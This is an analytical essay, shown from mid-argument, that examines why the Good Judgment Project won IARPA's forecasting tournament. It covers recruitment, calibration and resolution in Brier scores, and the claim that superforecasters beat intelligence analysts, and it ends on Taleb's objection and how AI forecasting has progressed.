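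IARPA's case study concludes that polls had overtaken markets. They had overtaken the older kind of market, but these results don't show that they had overtaken Hanson's. It therefore seems unlikely that George Mason lost mainly because it chose a market. Market prices can still leave out some of what traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining traders' own stated probabilities with the market price was more accurate than the price alone.

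### Better volunteers, or better management?

Mellers gave Luckbox a simpler reason: "We recruited more people than the other teams." IARPA's case study supports this. Four of the five teams struggled to find and keep enough volunteers, partly because continuous forecasting takes time, while the Good Judgment Project kept an "engaged and loyal" group. Hanson counted about 300 users a month in George Mason's market, whereas the Good Judgment Project started Year 1 with 2,246 participants.

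A large pool is especially useful for finding the few very good forecasters. The top 2% of 2,246 people is 45, compared with six in a pool of 300. In Year 4, any two of the elite teams that Atanasov and colleagues sampled (24 to 28 people in total) would have beaten the regular crowd of 430, even with the full algorithm applied to the crowd's forecasts.

George Mason's team reached a similar conclusion. In *Wanted: Elite Crowds*, a blog post from the tournament's second year, Hanson wrote that most of the value in DAGGRE came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. He thought the tournament's biggest lesson so far was that a wise crowd needs good people in it.

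The number of forecasters alone probably doesn't explain the project's win, however, because at least one rival also had many. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, David Budescu and Eva Chen, whose work Tetlock and colleagues credit to a competing program, analyzed forecasts from 1,233 people.

The project's volunteers may also have been better on average. Tetlock thinks the reputation of *Expert Political Judgment* attracted stronger forecasters, though he doesn't consider this the biggest factor. In Year 1, Ungar and colleagues compared the project's solo forecasters with another control group, using plain averages without weighting or extremizing. The project's forecasters did better, and the researchers described the other group as "less good (or less involved)."

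Tetlock also said the other teams had enough expertise but suffered from "mismanagement," while "we had a way better project manager." Murray told Krueger that rivals arrived with fixed ideas about what would work, such as a particular algorithm or a crowd of experts, while the project tried 12 conditions and kept the best. Both belonged to the winning team, and neither gave much detail. Murray's explanation is more convincing, because after Year 1 the project did drop a method that helped (showing solo forecasters the crowd's estimates) in favor of one that helped more (teamwork).

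### How much of the win was due to better methods?

The other teams had good methods too. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy report in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* that George Mason's market "substantially beat" a simple average in its first year. Tetlock and colleagues warn against assuming that the winner of a tournament contributes most to science, and credit the rivals with several discoveries. Budescu and Chen found a way to measure how much each person adds to the crowd's accuracy, which helps identify free riders. Mark Steyvers and others proposed judging forecasters by how well they rank events from less to more likely, which also lets decision-makers estimate how many false alarms to expect. Other researchers found ways to correct for overconfidence and for probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

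The teams had different volunteers, so their scores alone don't allow a fair comparison of their methods. The next best test is to try different formulas for combining forecasts on the same data. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and from a rival team that included University of Melbourne researchers. Most of their formulas beat a simple average or median, but most were also about as accurate as one another. They worked with groups of about ten people and did not weight anyone by past accuracy on similar questions, so this doesn't test the project's full algorithm. But it does suggest that a cleverer formula alone would not have given one team such a large lead.

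Comparisons between randomly assigned groups, and between different formulas applied to the same forecasts, show that the project's methods made its forecasts more accurate. But they don't show how much of its lead over the other teams came from those methods. The most effective method, putting the best few dozen forecasters together, depended on a large pool of people who stayed long enough to build up a record. With the same volunteers, at least one of the other teams would probably have come much closer to the project's accuracy.

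## Did the project show that geopolitical events can be forecast?

To find out whether anyone can forecast world events, one has to compare the forecasts with chance and with what happened, because a team can win a tournament with poor forecasts if its rivals' forecasts are worse.

The volunteers clearly beat chance. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015) studied 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years, excluding the superforecasters. Their average Brier score over 199 events was 0.30, while assigning equal probability to every possible outcome would have scored 0.53. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for guessing. The project's best algorithm reached 86.2%, according to Tetlock and colleagues.

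Chance is easy to beat, though. Most presidents stay in office through most three-month periods, and a forecaster who knows only that will do much better than random guessing. Splitting the Brier score into its components is a more demanding test.

### Calibration and resolution

For a yes-or-no event, Mellers and colleagues use this standard formula:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

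Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_k$ is the number of times the forecaster gave the probability $f_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happened. On the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, each term doubles.

The first term is calibration, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so smaller is better. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The formula subtracts resolution, so larger is better. The last term is the variability of the events themselves, which has nothing to do with skill. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

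If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.50. Another forecaster says 80% for 50 of the events, 40 of which happen, and 20% for the other 50, 10 of which happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.32.

Training improved calibration and resolution in both years. Teamwork improved resolution in both years and calibration in Year 2. Superforecasters did better on both measures than trained members of regular teams, and much of their accuracy came from greater resolution. So the best forecasters could tell which events were more likely, rather than just being cautious and staying near the average.

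### Forecasts of 100%

Calibration was worst when forecasters claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

Overconfidence greatly worsens a forecaster's Brier score. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always says 100% and is right 70% of the time will average 0.60, which is worse than the 0.50 they would get by always saying 50%. Saying 70% each time would have given them an average of 0.42.

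Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, using 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. About 8% of the forecasts claimed certainty, and 84% of those were right. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right more often, 90% of the time.

Overall, however, forecasters were only slightly overconfident. On average they gave their favored outcome a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time. The paper's abstract lists the gap as 3%, but these figures give 2.1 percentage points. Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had found an average gap of about 9 points, and the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book were overconfident by about 12 points.

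| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training worked mainly by making people less confident, and teamwork by making them right more often. It is less clear why even the untrained people working alone did so well. Feedback doesn't seem to explain it, because forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. People who rated themselves as experts on a question weren't reliably more accurate either.

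### What good forecasters had in common

Mellers, Stone and colleagues tested whether some people are consistently better forecasters than others. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions, too long for luck alone to explain.

The table shows how strongly various traits, conditions and habits correlated with accuracy. The original correlations are negative because lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy, so the signs here are reversed.

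| Trait, condition or habit | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of abstract patterns | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |

People's behavior during the tournament predicted their accuracy better than the intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness they started with. Those three together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for updating forecasts and time spent on them. All the predictors combined had a correlation of 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

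Updating mattered so much partly because scores covered every day a question was open. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, while the other links remained strong. An agency that needs one good estimate today should therefore give less weight to how often an analyst updates than the table suggests.

Intelligence also mattered less over time. The correlation between the pattern test and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50, which fits the idea that practice can make up for some differences in ability. But the volunteers were well above average, scoring almost as high as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, so the study can't show how much intelligence matters in the general population.

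### What their explanations revealed

In June 2026, Karvetski and colleagues looked for signs of good judgment in forecasters' written explanations. They analyzed 55,463 of the project's 424,764 explanations, keeping each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it was at least ten words long.

A language model, GPT-4o, rated every explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. The researchers had predicted how most of these patterns would relate to accuracy. They used a regression to combine the ratings into one score and tested it on forecasts that had not been used to fit it.

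The score correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, compared with 0.06 for older methods of analyzing text. For a person's accuracy over a season, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. Single forecasts are harder to judge because even a good forecast can turn out badly. Accurate forecasters tended to give reasons that matched their numbers and to pay attention to timing. Inaccurate ones tended to oversimplify and to treat each case as unique, ignoring similar past cases.

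Scoring forecasters' explanations was better for spotting weak forecasters than for picking out the best. It was also less informative than a track record. In a comparison across seasons, forecasters' accuracy in the current season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the previous season and at 0.55 with their explanation scores.

Other forecasters had rated some of the explanations during Year 4. For single forecasts, their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's score on the same explanations. The raters strongly favored long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

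GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes, since the events happened years before it was trained. The researchers therefore tried the method on newer forecasts, collected after the model's training data ended, and the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46.

### How far ahead could they see?

Tetlock has said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead did about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 80 days ahead. The published data give more support to the general idea than to the exact numbers.

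In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so forecasters could have made predictions 400 days ahead on very few of them. By the end of Year 3, the longest question had run for 549 days, but the average was only 114.

The Year 2 scores allow a rougher check. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in a question's first week, slightly better than the 0.28 of trained regular teams in the middle two weeks. On a question of average length, superforecasters therefore did better about 100 days ahead than trained teams did about 50 days ahead. Untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in the last week, so the superforecasters' lead in time over them was much longer. Superforecasters could probably forecast at least twice as far ahead as other forecasters with similar accuracy, and five times as far as the weakest group is plausible. But there is little evidence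 for any claim about forecasts 400 days ahead.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The project's best-known result is that superforecasters beat professional analysts who had access to secret information by about 30%. David Ignatius of The Washington Post reported a version of this in November 2013. Mellers and colleagues repeated the claim in a 2017 article, citing a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and others.

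Goldstein's study used 139 questions from Year 3 to compare the project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on the same events. The market's average Brier score was about 0.23. The project's best method, "All Surveys Logit," scored about 0.15, an advantage of 34.7%. It extremized a weighted combination of forecasts from both regular forecasters and superforecasters.

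*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), from the consultancy Arb Research, challenged the popular claim that the project's forecasters beat intelligence analysts. The study behind the claim polled the project's forecasters and combined their answers with a sophisticated algorithm, but it took the analysts' forecasts from a prediction market with few traders. The project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Arb argued that the algorithm explained part of the gap, and that analysts might have closed much of it if someone had polled them and combined their answers in the same way.

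The project had also picked its winning method after seeing the results, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. That probably matters little here, since several of its other methods were within 2% of the best.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replying for Good Judgment Inc., conceded that there were no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that the company's website had added to the confusion. They noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, and wondered whether he had seen Year 2 forecasts instead.

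They offered an indirect comparison instead. In Year 4, superforecasters traded in their own market, which was not significantly more or less accurate than All Surveys Logit. If the same had been true in Year 3, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by about as much as All Surveys Logit did. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because it combines results from different years and depends on reading "no significant difference" as "equal."

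Arb's explanation probably isn't complete either. In the Year 4 comparison by Atanasov and colleagues, a poll of regular forecasters beat a market of regular forecasters by only about 6%. That is far less than the 34.7% advantage in Year 3, so some of the Year 3 advantage probably came from the superforecasters in the poll. Giving analysts and superforecasters the same questions in the same system would settle the matter, but nobody ran that test.

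It's also unclear how well the market represented analysts. Its several hundred regular participants were volunteers trading for play points. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting, noted in the discussion of Arb's review that analysts specialize. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble.

Intelligence agencies normally made forecasts in written reports, not through the market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found the market more accurate than these reports. If so, the project's lead over the reports might have been even larger than its lead over the market. But the reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*,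 disputed the result. The analysts who were better forecasters also gave estimates that made the reports look more accurate, which suggests that the study partly measured the analysts' own forecasting skill.

Later evidence gives little reason to expect superforecasters to be much more accurate than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

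### What kind of questions?

IARPA chose questions that had clear answers, mattered to US policy and would generally resolve within a year. It also tried to avoid events with a chance of happening below 10% or above 90%, because it considered them too easy to forecast.

These choices made scoring possible but limit what the results show. One question asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. A health official would also want to know how bad an outbreak might become, or which disease to worry about. The tournament tested whether people could answer well-formed questions that someone else had written.

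The "contingent" questions that gave the program its name posed a further problem. One asked how likely North Korea was to conduct another nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and how likely if it did not. Only one of those conditions could come true, so the project could score only half of each answer. It could not score the forecast for the course not taken, though policymakers often want to know what would happen if they acted differently.

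### Why one miss proves little

In the South China Sea stabbing case, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, the scores they would have received for forecasting about 15% and 19% throughout. If nobody had died, the trained teams would have scored better, at about 0.05 against 0.07. Their forecast was better if the true chance was below about 17%, but we can't tell from a single outcome whether it was.

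Mellers and colleagues call the stabbing a "close-call" event, one that could easily have gone the other way. Some philosophers and economists have doubted that such one-off events have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the skeptics. They also cite the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on what one compares it with.

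One can test a forecaster without settling that argument. It isn't very surprising if one event happens after a forecast of 20%. But if three unrelated events in a row happened after forecasts of 20%, the forecaster would have been either wrong or very unlucky, since the chance of all three happening would be less than 1% if the forecasts were right.

Good Judgment Inc.'s superforecasters had a much more serious miss when they did not expect Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the same reasoning, the invasion doesn't refute their probability, but that is little help to anyone who relied on it. An average Brier score gives a major war the same weight as a routine election.

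### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* that rare, extreme events shape history most, and that nobody can reliably forecast them. If so, a good record on ordinary questions could give people false confidence. Taleb also objects to yes-or-no questions because they ignore the size of an event. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a war will kill more than 1,000 people gets the same score whether it kills 2,000 or two million.

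In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock concedes that there is no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the September 11 attacks. But he argues that they can forecast much of what follows a shock, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban would give up Osama bin Laden. He also argues that slow, ordinary changes add up and can matter as much as sudden ones.

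This is a good defense of forecasting as a tool for agencies, which spend much of their time on such follow-up questions. It doesn't resolve Taleb's point about extreme events, and the tournament's results can't resolve it either. IARPA tried to leave out events that were less than 10% likely, so there is very little evidence on whether even the best forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

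### Does the skill carry over to AI?

Superforecasters have done less well at forecasting AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer. AI's own forecasting has improved. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that language models still trailed a group of expert forecasters on 464 questions. By July 2026, several had drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares the latest models with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024.
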